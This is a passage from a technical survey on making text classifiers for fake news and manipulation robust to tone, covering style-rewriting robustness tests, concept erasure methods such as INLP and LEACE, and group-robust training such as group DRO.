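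It is less clear how much tone misleads detectors trained on ordinary data. Wan and colleagues also looked for natural shortcuts in unedited texts. They sorted the texts into subjective and neutral ones, then chose training and test sets so that the link between subjectivity and the label in one was reversed in the other. DeBERTa's accuracy fell on eight of the 16 datasets, stayed the same on five and rose on three. The test sets contained between two and 92 texts, so many of these results could be due to chance.

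Removing a shortcut also doesn't give a classifier the knowledge to judge content. Wan and colleagues built two datasets of plain one-sentence claims, such as a claim about when someone last stood on the moon, and made the false ones by inserting a wrong answer. Tone didn't help separate true claims from false ones, and trained detectors did only slightly better than guessing. Claims like the one about the voucher pose the same problem for a manipulation classifier.

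### Why prompted models look fragile in one test and robust in another

Both studies also tested language models zero-shot, with only an instruction and no training on examples, and their conclusions appear to conflict. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 69.6 to 42.1 on PolitiFact and from 80.0 to 59.6 on LUN. Wan and colleagues call prompted models robust, since changing formality moved Mistral's score from 53.9% to 54.3% and Llama 3's from 58.8% to 56.4%.

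Part of the explanation is that the models in the second study were barely better than guessing to begin with, so their accuracy couldn't fall far unless their errors became systematic. But Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, show that low starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation. They ran three small prompted models on Wu and colleagues' test articles. On GossipCop, Llama 3 started at 59.6%, about where it started in Wan and colleagues' study, and fell to 32.8% under the most damaging rewrites. All three models fell below 50% on all three datasets.

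Wan and colleagues' averaging probably matters more. Suppose a prompted model calls every informal text fake and every formal text real. It scores 100% when the fake texts are informal and 0% when they are formal, so it averages 50% and looks unaffected by tone, even though its flip rate would be 100%. Averaging is reasonable for their purpose, because they want to know whether a classifier learns a shortcut from its training data, and a prompted model has no such data. Wu and colleagues use only the pairing that contradicts common expectations, with sober fake news and sensational real news, so their test exposes a bias the model already had.

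The two results are compatible because prompted models can't learn a shortcut from a dataset they weren't trained on, but they can still associate certain tones with fake news. A developer who uses a prompted model to judge manipulation should test it on calm manipulative text and heated honest text, where relying on tone would give the wrong answer, and report that result separately.

Sensational and emotional rewrites hurt the classifiers more than sober ones. Singh and colleagues compared each training article with its four GPT-3.5 rewrites and measured calibration error, roughly the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The sober rewrites changed this gap by between −3 and +10 percentage points. The sensational and emotional ones widened it by 22 to 40 points and cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original value. The models' confidence did not fall. On LUN, it stayed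 near 95% under attack while accuracy was around or below chance, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would miss these errors.

Wu and colleagues' four test sets show the same pattern. In each set, the real articles imitate one of two tabloids and the fake ones imitate CNN or the New York Times. On LUN, Llama 3 scored about 37% when the real articles imitated the National Enquirer and about 59% when they imitated The Sun. The choice of respectable newspaper made little difference. About half the articles are real, and only those change when the tabloid changes, so the model's accuracy on real articles must have been roughly 44 percentage points lower in the National Enquirer's style. For a manipulation classifier, the equivalent mistake would be flagging honest warnings because they are heated.

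Singh and colleagues give two reasons for caution. GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and its sensational articles may be unusually similar to one another. Heated rewrites may also be so unlike ordinary news that the models would do worse on them at any task, such as naming the topic. They did not test this, and they call that test the most important experiment still to do.

### Searching for harder tones

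SheepDog uses four fixed tones, so its classifier may be unprepared for a fifth. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, search for new tones as training proceeds. Their method, AdStyle, runs for ten rounds. In each round:

1. GPT-3.5 sees earlier rewriting instructions, each with a score for how well the detector coped, and proposes 30 new ones that should confuse it more.
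2. The method tries each instruction on 30 training articles. An instruction does best if it pushes the detector's AUROC toward 50, the level of guessing.
3. It picks three instructions that confuse the detector, keep the meaning and differ from one another.
4. The detector trains on the original articles together with versions rewritten under those three instructions.

The instructions soon go far beyond "neutral" and "sensational." Early ones specify a "sarcastic and mocking tone" or a "chaotic and disorganized tone," and a later one specifies "a malevolent and apocalyptic tone with a sense of impending doom and destruction."

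On PolitiFact articles rewritten in the styles of four newspapers, a plain detector had an average AUROC of 85.5, SheepDog 90.1 and AdStyle 94.0. AdStyle's advantage over SheepDog was larger with a tenth of the training data (78.3 against 65.3) and very small on GossipCop with all the training data (87.2 against 86.7). Park and colleagues also tested on PolitiFact articles rewritten by Gemini-Pro, which is better evidence because a different model wrote the training rewrites. AdStyle scored 91.2, SheepDog 89.0 and the plain detector 83.1, so both methods kept most of their advantage over the plain detector.

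Feedback about the detector's weaknesses appears to help more than the criteria for choosing proposals. Without the feedback, average AUROC on the four styles fell from 94.0 to 88.3. It fell only to 93.0 when three of the 30 proposals were chosen at random instead of by the three criteria.

These scores are weaker evidence of tone invariance than they seem. Park and colleagues report a separate result for each newspaper's style, apparently after rewriting all the test articles in that style. Real and fake articles then share a tone, so the link between tone and label disappears instead of reversing. AUROC also depends only on how a detector ranks the articles within one test set. Suppose a manipulation classifier gives every honest message 0.3 when it is calm and 0.6 when it is heated, and every manipulative message 0.6 when it is calm and 0.9 when it is heated. Its AUROC is a perfect 100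 when each tone is tested separately, but with a threshold of 0.5 it still flags every heated honest message.

Park and colleagues' results for prompted models are consistent with those of Singh and colleagues. GPT-4 scored 78.2 on the original PolitiFact articles and 60.2 on articles in the National Enquirer's style, the lowest of its four scores. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

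Another approach discards tone instead of varying it. *FactGuard* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract the events an article describes, so that writing style has less influence on the verdict. The paper reports better accuracy and robustness than existing methods on two datasets. Extraction should keep both false claims in the heated message about the voucher and drop "NOW!" It would keep almost nothing from the angry reply about the refund.

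### Whether a rewrite changes only the tone

All these methods assume that the rewriter changes only the tone. Wu and colleagues checked this with GPT-3.5, the same model that did the rewriting. They had it summarize the central claim of one version of an article, then asked it whether the other version supported that claim. It answered yes for 86% to 89% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the direction.

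The check covered only rewrites in the objective tone. Tabloid rewrites seem more likely to exaggerate or invent details, and prompted models did worst on the tabloid versions of real articles. If some of those versions had become false, a detector that called them fake was right, and the measured effect of tone is too large.

Wan and colleagues showed three experts 200 pairs of texts and asked whether the two texts in each pair described the same fact. Half of the pairs were an original and its rewrite, and the other half were two random texts. The experts were right 91.2% of the time on average. Random pairs are easy to judge, so most of the mistakes probably concerned the rewrites. If all of them did, each expert rejected between 12 and 26 of the 100 rewrites. Some of the rejected rewrites may have come from an instruction to turn a sentence into a news story, which Wan and colleagues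 say led the model to fabricate many details.

They also measured text similarity and found that rewrites resembled their originals far more than random texts did. This is a weak test, since changing "may" to "will" would hardly affect such a score.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rewrote a gossip article in an objective and professional tone, which made it calmer but also weakened its claims. The original said that someone "is clearly using" a year off to party, while the rewrite begins "It appears that." The original described photos of her doing something illegal, while the rewrite says they showed her "allegedly" doing it. A detector trained to give both versions the same label learns to ignore the difference between making an accusation and reporting one.

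Language models also leave their own marks on the text they rewrite. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors classified real news as fake after a language model paraphrased it. Llama 3 often refused to rewrite misinformation when Wan and colleagues asked it to imitate an author's age or gender. If a developer left such refusals in the training data, they would reveal the label. Models might well also refuse to make a manipulative message more emotional.

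*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial correction for these side effects. It measures how much one property of an answer, such as its length or sentiment, changes the score it gets from a reward model. When a language model rewrites the answer to remove that property, it may also fix typos or tidy the grammar, so the difference between the two scores includes the effect of those changes.

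Their solution is to rewrite twice. Applied to a manipulation classifier f and a heated message x, the obvious estimate of the effect of heat is

f(x) − f(calm(x)),

whereas the corrected estimate is

f(heated(calm(x))) − f(calm(x)).

The rewriter produces both texts in the second formula, so if it always fixes typos, neither text has any and typos don't affect the comparison.

To test this, Reber and colleagues chose a property that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. In one example with typos in 30% of the words, the original review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. The simple comparison, between the original and the first rewrite, suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score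 by two points. The corrected comparison, between the two rewrites, shows no effect. Over the whole dataset, the error in the simple estimate grew as they added typos, while the corrected estimate stayed near zero.

The proof that the method works assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score separately from the property under study. Typos plausibly meet the first condition, because GPT-4o fixes them in either direction, but hedges probably don't. A rewriter that makes a text calmer may add "allegedly," while one that makes it more heated may remove that word or add a threat. Those changes would not cancel, so the estimate would mix the effects of affect and certainty.

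The correction also yields only an average, in which opposite effects on different messages can cancel out, and it does not fix a bad training text. A developer could still use the idea by training on the calm rewrite and a second rewrite that makes the calm one heated again, so that both texts contain traces of the same model's writing. Reber and colleagues note that rewrite quality has no ground truth and that someone has to read the texts and judge.

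### When the calm version is no longer manipulative

A perfect rewriter would not solve the problem for every kind of manipulation. Suppose someone writes to a friend:

"After EVERYTHING I've done for you, you can't even lend me 200 dollars?! I guess I know what I mean to you."

A language model asked for a neutral version might write "I have helped you in the past. Could you lend me 200 dollars?" The rewrite keeps the request and the reason for it, and it might well pass a check like Wu and colleagues' because the central claim is unchanged. But it no longer makes the friend feel guilty for hesitating, and most people would call it an ordinary request.

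If a rewrite turns a guilt trip into a polite request and the developer copies the label "manipulative" to it, the classifier learns to flag polite requests. A penalty like L_style causes a similar problem even without a copied label, because it pushes the classifier to score both versions alike.

Rewriting honest messages in a more heated tone carries the opposite risk, that the rewrite becomes manipulative. "Please send in your claim by Friday" might become "Send in your claim by Friday or you'll lose EVERYTHING!" Training on that rewrite with the original label would teach the classifier that invented threats are honest. AdStyle's instructions to use an apocalyptic tone seem especially likely to cause this. AdStyle uses its check on meaning only as one of three criteria for choosing an instruction, so it doesn't reject individual rewrites that change the meaning.

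The fake-news experiments could not have revealed these errors, because their labels concern truth. To find them, a developer would need people to judge the rewritten messages again, preferably without seeing the originals. The developer can use the pairs whose label stays the same to train the classifier to ignore tone, and can keep the other pairs after correcting the label on the rewrite. The guilt trip and the polite request would then work like a label-flipping edit, teaching the classifier that the tone made the guilt trip manipulative.

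## Experiments with removing tone from the model's internal representation

When developers edit or rewrite training texts, someone has to check that each new version has the right label. A developer can avoid this work by changing the encoder's numerical representation of each text instead of the text itself. If that representation contained no information about tone, a verdict computed from it could not depend on tone. This approach requires a tone label for every training text.

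### Training an encoder to defeat a tone head

Adversarial removal trains three networks together: the encoder, a manipulation head that predicts the label from the encoder's numbers, and a tone head that predicts from the same numbers whether the text is heated or calm. Each training step has four parts:

1. The encoder turns some texts into numbers, and both heads make their predictions.
2. Each head adjusts its own weights to reduce its own errors.
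3. Each head passes back a gradient, which tells the encoder how to change so that the head makes fewer errors.
4. The manipulation head's gradient reaches the encoder unchanged. A gradient-reversal layer multiplies the tone head's gradient by −λ, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes tone harder to predict.

The tone head therefore minimizes its own loss, L_tone, while the encoder and the manipulation head minimize

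L_manipulation − λL_tone.

The weight λ controls the tradeoff between classifying manipulation accurately and removing tone from the encoder's representation. When λ is zero, the tone head has no influence on the encoder. If λ is too large, the encoder may discard all other information along with tone.

Training seems to have succeeded when the tone head's accuracy falls to chance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether chance accuracy means the attribute is gone. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either sentiment or whether a tweet mentioned another user. The attributes to remove were the author's race, gender and age. The race labels were predicted from the author's location and words, so they largely reflected dialect. They balanced the data so that no attribute predicted the main label.

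After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to recover the attribute. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary. The table shows the attacker's accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker without removal | Attacker after removal | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
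| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

The adversary's accuracy was about 50% in every case. For sentiment and race it was 49.0%, but the attacker reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on tweets not used in training. Removal reduced the leak, but for gender it eliminated less than two of the attacker's ten percentage points above chance.

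The likely reason is that the encoder only has to hide the attribute from the adversary it is training against. Both keep changing, so the adversary may never learn to use the traces that remain, while an attacker trained on a frozen encoder can. Elazar and Goldberg found that attackers recovered the attribute even from the encoder's training tweets, which rules out the explanation that the encoder had merely memorized how to hide it in those tweets. They also found that the tweets attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which attackers disagreed. Rare words such as "Bestfrand" may appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide what they reveal. An encoder trained against a tone head might similarly hide the tone of "NOW!" but not that of an unusual insult.

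Stronger adversaries helped somewhat, but no setting worked best for every task. Training against five adversaries at once cut the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn the main task. Setting λ to 5 reduced sentiment accuracy to 50%.

Elazar and Goldberg also tried data in which race and sentiment were correlated, as tone and manipulation are in the invented set of 1,000 texts. The attacker's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five. Sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.8% with one adversary and 71.5% with five. Some of that loss is intended, because race had become a useful shortcut for predicting sentiment.

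These results don't show how many sentiment predictions depended on race, because a model can represent an attribute without using it in its predictions. Similarly, if an attacker can recover tone 60% of the time, a developer knows that removal was incomplete but still needs a flip rate to find out whether any verdict changes when the capitals are removed.

### Erasing tone from a finished encoder

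Concept erasure edits the representation after training, which avoids having to train networks against each other. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). To remove tone, INLP would first train a linear classifier to predict tone from the encoder's numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it relies on a single direction in the space of representations. INLP removes all variation along that direction, which makes the classifier useless. It then trains another linear classifier on what is left, and repeats the process until no linear classifier can predict tone better than guessing.

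Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender associations from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a single word. Before erasure, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%, so the vectors still contained information about gender.

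Many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as those 35 rounds and changed the rest of the space less.

The theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) implies that linear erasure of tone succeeds exactly when heated and calm texts have the same average representation. Success means that no linear classifier can predict tone with a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, including the usual training losses. The proof shows that a linear classifier's loss is at least as high as it would be if each text's representation were replaced by its group's average. If the two averages are equal, the classifier would then give every text the same output, which is a constant guess.

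Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

x is a text's representation and μ is the average representation over all texts. W rescales the space so that the numbers have equal variance and are uncorrelated, P picks out the part correlated with tone, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts that part from x. The guarantee holds exactly for the texts used to compute the averages, and only approximately for new ones.

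In a test on short biographies, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's ability to detect gender in BERT's representations to chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues also compared how often the profession classifier correctly identified men and women in the same profession. The gap between the two rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations. A linear classifier could therefore still treat men and women in the same profession differently, even though linear classifiers could no longer detect gender across the whole dataset.

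Nonlinear readers are harder to block. Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart, for example if one surrounds the other in a ring. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can block every nonlinear reader without destroying useful information, unless they know in detail how the data was produced. In the worst case, a representation could contain an attribute in encrypted form, which would be as hard to find and erase as any encrypted message. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural networks instead of linear classifiers to decide what to erase, which should catch some traces that linear methods miss.

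The guarantee is most useful when a linear manipulation head receives the edited numbers directly. If the edit happens in an early layer, the later layers process those numbers nonlinearly. Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE to every layer of several language models in turn, erasing information about parts of speech such as "noun" and "verb." For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The models evidently relied on linear information about grammar. The experiment does not show whether erasing something as narrow as anger would work as cleanly.

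### When tone and the label are correlated

An eraser can hide tone but also damage information about content. Suppose an encoder gives each of the 1,000 invented texts two numbers. The content number is 1 for manipulative texts and −1 for honest ones. The tone number is positive for heated texts and negative for calm ones, and is more extreme in the two rarer types. The manipulation head uses only the content number, so it already ignores tone and classifies every text correctly, and an eraser should not make it less accurate.

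The table shows the content number after three kinds of erasure. After each one, the tone number is a fixed multiple of the content number, so it adds no information.

| Type | Texts | Content, tone before erasure | After one INLP round | After LEACE | After erasure within each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated, manipulative | 400 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Calm, manipulative | 100 | 1, −3 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
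| Heated, honest | 100 | −1, 3 | −2 | −1.6 | −1 |
| Calm, honest | 400 | −1, −1 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |

INLP begins by training a tone classifier. The tone number alone would be enough for perfect accuracy, but the support vector machine that Ravfogel and colleagues used on words favors a wide margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest texts. That distance is 1 if the classifier uses only the tone number and about 1.41 if it gives the tone and content numbers equal weight. The classifier therefore uses content too, and erasing its direction erases content. The 400 heated manipulative texts and the 400 calm honest ones end up in the same place, so no manipulation head can get more than 600 texts right. Tone can still be partly predicted, so INLP runs a second round, which removes everything that was left.

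LEACE does better, because every manipulative text keeps a positive number and every honest one a negative number. Heated and calm texts both average zero, so a linear tone classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing. Tone can still be recovered from the numbers, though. Among manipulative texts, heated ones have the value 0.4 and calm ones 1.6. A nonlinear rule could identify the tone of all 1,000 texts. A simple cutoff at zero would get 80% right, because it recovers the label and the label predicts tone. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which covers loss rather than accuracy. After the erasure, the manipulation head also scores calm manipulation higher than heated manipulation, a bias it didn't have before.

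Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that the first kind of damage can happen even under ideal conditions, where separate parts of the representation hold the attribute and the main-task features. The same tendency toward wide margins affects adversarial removal. They show that an encoder that keeps the attribute can leave the adversary exactly as inaccurate as one that removes it, while giving the main-task head a wider margin. Training may therefore produce the encoder that keeps the attribute.

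To test this, they trained "clean" classifiers that could not learn a link between the attribute and the label, because every training text had the same value of the attribute. A good removal method should not affect such a classifier. One task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the attribute to remove was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never." Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. On two tasks with tweets, where the attributes were race and gender, accuracy fell below 60%.

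Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the attribute to remove. When accuracy first dropped, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. This was more than before any removal, because INLP had mixed length into features that had not contained it.

To test adversarial removal, Kumar and colleagues compared a model's accuracy with that of a clean classifier on examples that break the correlation. For tone, these would be calm manipulative texts and heated honest ones. If the clean classifier scored 75% and the model 60%, the "spuriousness score" would be 1 − 60/75, or 0.2. Adversarial training lowered this score for negation, though not to near zero, and made no significant difference for race or gender. When they started from a clean classifier,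 adversarial training made it rely on the attribute it was meant to forget.

The adversary's accuracy is also hard to interpret when tone and manipulation are correlated in the data. In the invented set, a perfect manipulation classifier's verdicts alone predict tone 80% of the time, so a tone head with that accuracy does not show whether the encoder has kept tone itself or only content that predicts it.

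A drop in accuracy after erasure is weak evidence that a classifier needed the erased attribute, because classifiers that don't use the attribute show such drops too. This casts some doubt on Joshi, Pan and He's experiment, in which accuracy fell after they erased word overlap, unless overlap and the label were uncorrelated in the data used for the erasure.

Erasing tone separately within each label avoids the damage in the example, as the last column of the table shows. Ravfogel and colleagues had already proposed a version of this that trains each round's classifier on texts with a single main-task label. They noted that gender might be hidden across a whole dataset of biographies but still detectable within the nurses' biographies.

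He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if the label and the attribute are correlated, linear erasure across the whole dataset is incompatible with linear erasure within each label, unless the representation loses all linear information about the label. In the invented set, 80% of heated texts and 20% of calm ones are manipulative. Suppose heated and calm texts have the same average representation within each label, a for manipulative texts and b for honest ones. The overall averages are then 0.8a + 0.2b for heated texts and 0.2a + 0.8b for calm ones. They differ by 0.6(a − b), which is zero only if manipulative and honest texts also have the same average.

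He and colleagues tested this on images. They used LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and for all four image models, the erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same label. In chest X-rays, they erased the presence of a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. Their within-label version of LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with ordinary LEACE, and leaked about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as ordinary LEACE did. The theorem also applies to text representations, but the effects may differ in size. Within-label erasure is also the wrong choice if the correlation comes from annotators who mistook a heated tone for manipulation, for the same reason that Veitch and colleagues' conditional penalty would be.

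### How far style representations leave content behind

Tone would be much easier to erase if it had its own part of the representation. Authorship researchers have tried to build representations that contain only style, and their results give some idea of how separable style is from content.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained RoBERTa to pick which of two Reddit posts had the same author as a third. In their best version, the wrong answer came from the same conversation as the third post, so topic was little help. They then tested whether the model relied more on style than on content. Given a sentence, it had to pick an unrelated sentence in the same style over a paraphrase in a different style. The original RoBERTa did so 5% of the time and the trained model 42%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

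The scores behind this average varied widely by style. For formal versus informal language, the score rose from 9% to 69%, so the trained model usually put style first. For complex versus simple language it reached only 24%, and for contractions only 4%. The test is hard because the wrong answer often shares most of its words with the original sentence. But these figures suggest that a model can separate some kinds of style from content better than others.

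Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, tested a representation designed to find texts by the same author. They first hid all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in its training data, which made up nearly half of the words. Its search performance on ordinary text changed surprisingly little, so it could work without much of the content. Then they paraphrased the search queries, and the search score on Reddit posts fell from 0.263 to 0.026, where 1 means that a text by the right author always comes first.

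Style also affected SBERT, a representation that researchers generally use to compare meanings. When Wang and colleagues ran the same test with SBERT, its score on Amazon reviews fell from 0.165 to 0.069. The paraphrases may have changed some meanings, but they scored about as faithful in automatic checks as a standard collection of human-approved paraphrases. A developer who wants to keep only content therefore cannot assume that switching to a representation like SBERT removes tone.

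Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove all the content from a document and keep its style. They say some aspects of writing probably don't belong clearly to either, citing a 2020 paper by Jafaritazehjani and colleagues on whether a model can learn the distinction. This fits the earlier finding by Wibisono and Wang that two style representations revealed a sentence's topic almost perfectly. Separation may still be possible, since a better training method might leave less content behind.

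### From race and gender to affect and certainty

None of these experiments removed affect or certainty from a classifier. Elazar and Goldberg's closest task was sentiment prediction, but sentiment was the label they wanted to keep. Wegmann and colleagues tested formality, complexity, contractions and the replacement of letters by numbers. Joshi, Pan and He erased "!!", which marks tone, but in their task it was unrelated to the sentence's meaning.

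Researchers have also tried to remove sentiment for a different purpose, which is to rewrite texts in a new style. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) surveys this work. One method it describes uses adversarial training to try to keep sentiment out of the content representation and content out of the sentiment representation, so that a generator can combine the old content with a new sentiment. The technique can therefore be applied to something close to affect, but the goal is a convincing rewrite, and reversing a text's sentiment usually changes its claims too. Troiano and colleagues also report that rewrites that preserve meaning usually change the style only slightly, as one would expect if meaning and style are hard to separate.

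The experiments on demographic attributes are still quite strong evidence that a tone head's failure to predict tone doesn't prove the encoder has removed it. That problem comes from the training method, so it should affect any attribute. Tone may even be harder to hide than gender, which Elazar and Goldberg's classifier could predict from a tweet only 67.7% of the time, even though it was trained to do so. Capitals, exclamation marks and angry words are probably much easier to detect, so an encoder would have more to remove.

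The harm from removing tone is harder to predict. An author's gender rarely changes whether a tweet is positive, so erasing gender perfectly would do little harm to a sentiment classifier. But some messages manipulate through anger, and erasing the anger could remove evidence of the manipulation.

Kumar and colleagues' negation experiment is probably a better guide to removing certainty than the experiments on race and gender. Like "not," words such as "may" and "will" are short, common and part of the claim. An eraser that removed certainty completely would leave the manipulation head unable to distinguish "This may cause harm" from "This will cause harm."

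A developer can adapt Kumar and colleagues' test to check an eraser before relying on it. The developer first trains a manipulation classifier only on calm texts, so that it can't learn to associate a heated tone with manipulation, then applies the eraser and compares flip rates and worst-group accuracy before and after. If the flip rate rises or the accuracy falls, the eraser has damaged a classifier that didn't need correcting.

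## Experiments with training for the worst-served combination of label and tone

Group-robust training changes how much each training text counts, so that a classifier can't do well while performing poorly on the rare combinations of label and tone. In the invented set of 1,000 texts, these are the 100 calm manipulative texts and the 100 heated honest ones. The method doesn't change the texts themselves or try to hide tone from the classifier.

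This is less demanding than counterfactual invariance, because the classifier may still use tone as long as it is accurate in every group. That could help with messages like the toaster advertisement, where the correct label depends on whether the alarmed tone is proportionate to the danger.

### Giving the worst group more weight

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of error that penalizes confident mistakes most. Suppose the loss is 0.2 in each of the two common groups and 1.8 in each of the two rare ones. The average over all 1,000 texts is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.52, which does not show how badly the classifier does on the rare texts.

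Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimize the highest group loss instead:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ).

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters and L_g is its average loss on group g. In the example, training would try to lower the 1.8 rather than the 0.52. This method, called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), protects against changes in the mix of groups, because a classifier whose loss is at most 0.5 in every group has an average loss of at most 0.5 on any mixture of those groups, including the reversed test set.

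The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

q_g ← q_g exp(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(ηL_h).

The step size η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose all four groups start at 0.25 and η is 1. The common groups' weights become 0.25 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.305, and the rare groups' weights become 0.25 × e^1.8 ≈ 1.512. The four weights add up to about 3.635, and dividing each by that total gives 0.084 for each common group and 0.416 for each rare one.

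The classifier then takes a training step in which each group's loss counts in proportion to its new weight. The rare groups together now have 83% of the weight, compared with 20% in ordinary training. If their losses stayed at 1.8, a second update would raise each rare group's weight to 0.48. Normally the training step lowers their losses, so their weights grow more slowly, and a common group regains weight if its loss becomes the highest. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest loss at every step, was unstable in some settings. Their version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

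### Why the weights are not enough

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs and on MultiNLI (also called MNLI), a dataset of sentence pairs. Veitch and colleagues' conditional penalty also improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. The shortcut in this dataset is a negation word, such as "never," in the second sentence. About 76% of training pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others. Combining the three possible answers with the presence or absence of a negation word gives six groups. The smallest, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, contains pairs in which the first sentence implies the second despite a negation word.

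At first, group DRO barely improved worst-group accuracy on new pairs, which was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% under ordinary training. BERT can memorize its training examples, and after long training it got 99.0% right even in its worst training group. Almost no loss was left in any group, so group DRO had nothing to prioritize. A manipulation classifier could similarly memorize the 100 calm manipulative texts and still judge new messages by their tone.

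The remedy was to stop training early, before the model memorized the rare examples. The table shows test accuracy on MultiNLI after Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method's settings.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling from every group | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO gained 11.3 points in the worst group and lost 1.4 on average. Equal sampling did worse than ordinary training on both measures. The largest group is 44 times the size of the smallest, so equal sampling drew each pair in the smallest group 44 times as often as each pair in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that this overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. On the photographs, equal sampling did nearly as well as group DRO. In the invented set the ratio is only four to one, so equal sampling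 might be good enough there.

They also tried adding a term, C/√n_g, to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant chosen by the developer. The term is larger for smaller groups because a model memorizes them more easily. In the invented set, it would be twice as large for groups of 100 as for groups of 400. On bird photographs, adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

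The MultiNLI result is encouraging for certainty because hedges, like negation words, are part of what a text claims. Erasing negation damaged the classifiers in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but group DRO made the model more accurate where negation was misleading, and the model could still use negation words.

### Balancing the data

A developer can also balance the groups once, before training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of doing this. Subsetting discards texts from the larger groups. In the invented set, it would discard 600 texts and leave 100 of each type. Upsampling keeps all the texts but draws the rare ones more often, and upweighting multiplies the loss on the rare ones. All three methods need a tone label for every text.

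Class balancing is cheaper because it balances only the labels, and so needs no tone labels. It would do nothing for the invented set, which already has 500 manipulative and 500 honest texts. It can do a lot for a dataset with few positive examples, such as CivilComments, the other standard text benchmark. A classifier has to say whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity such as a religion or race. These are the numbers of training comments:

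| | Mentions an identity | Mentions none |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 17,784 | 12,731 |
| Not toxic | 90,337 | 148,186 |

The largest group is about 12 times the size of the smallest. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal total weight would reduce the ratio to about 1.6, and the developer would not need to know which comments mention an identity.

But how the developer balances the data matters a great deal. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, upsampling and upweighting made worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fall sharply as training went on, whether they balanced the groups or only the classes. Upweighting by group also collapsed on MultiNLI. Subsetting did not cause such a collapse on either dataset, although it discards data. Average accuracy changed much less, so a developer who watched only the average could miss the problem. (A classifier that called every CivilComments test comment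 harmless would score 89% on average and 0% in its worst group.)

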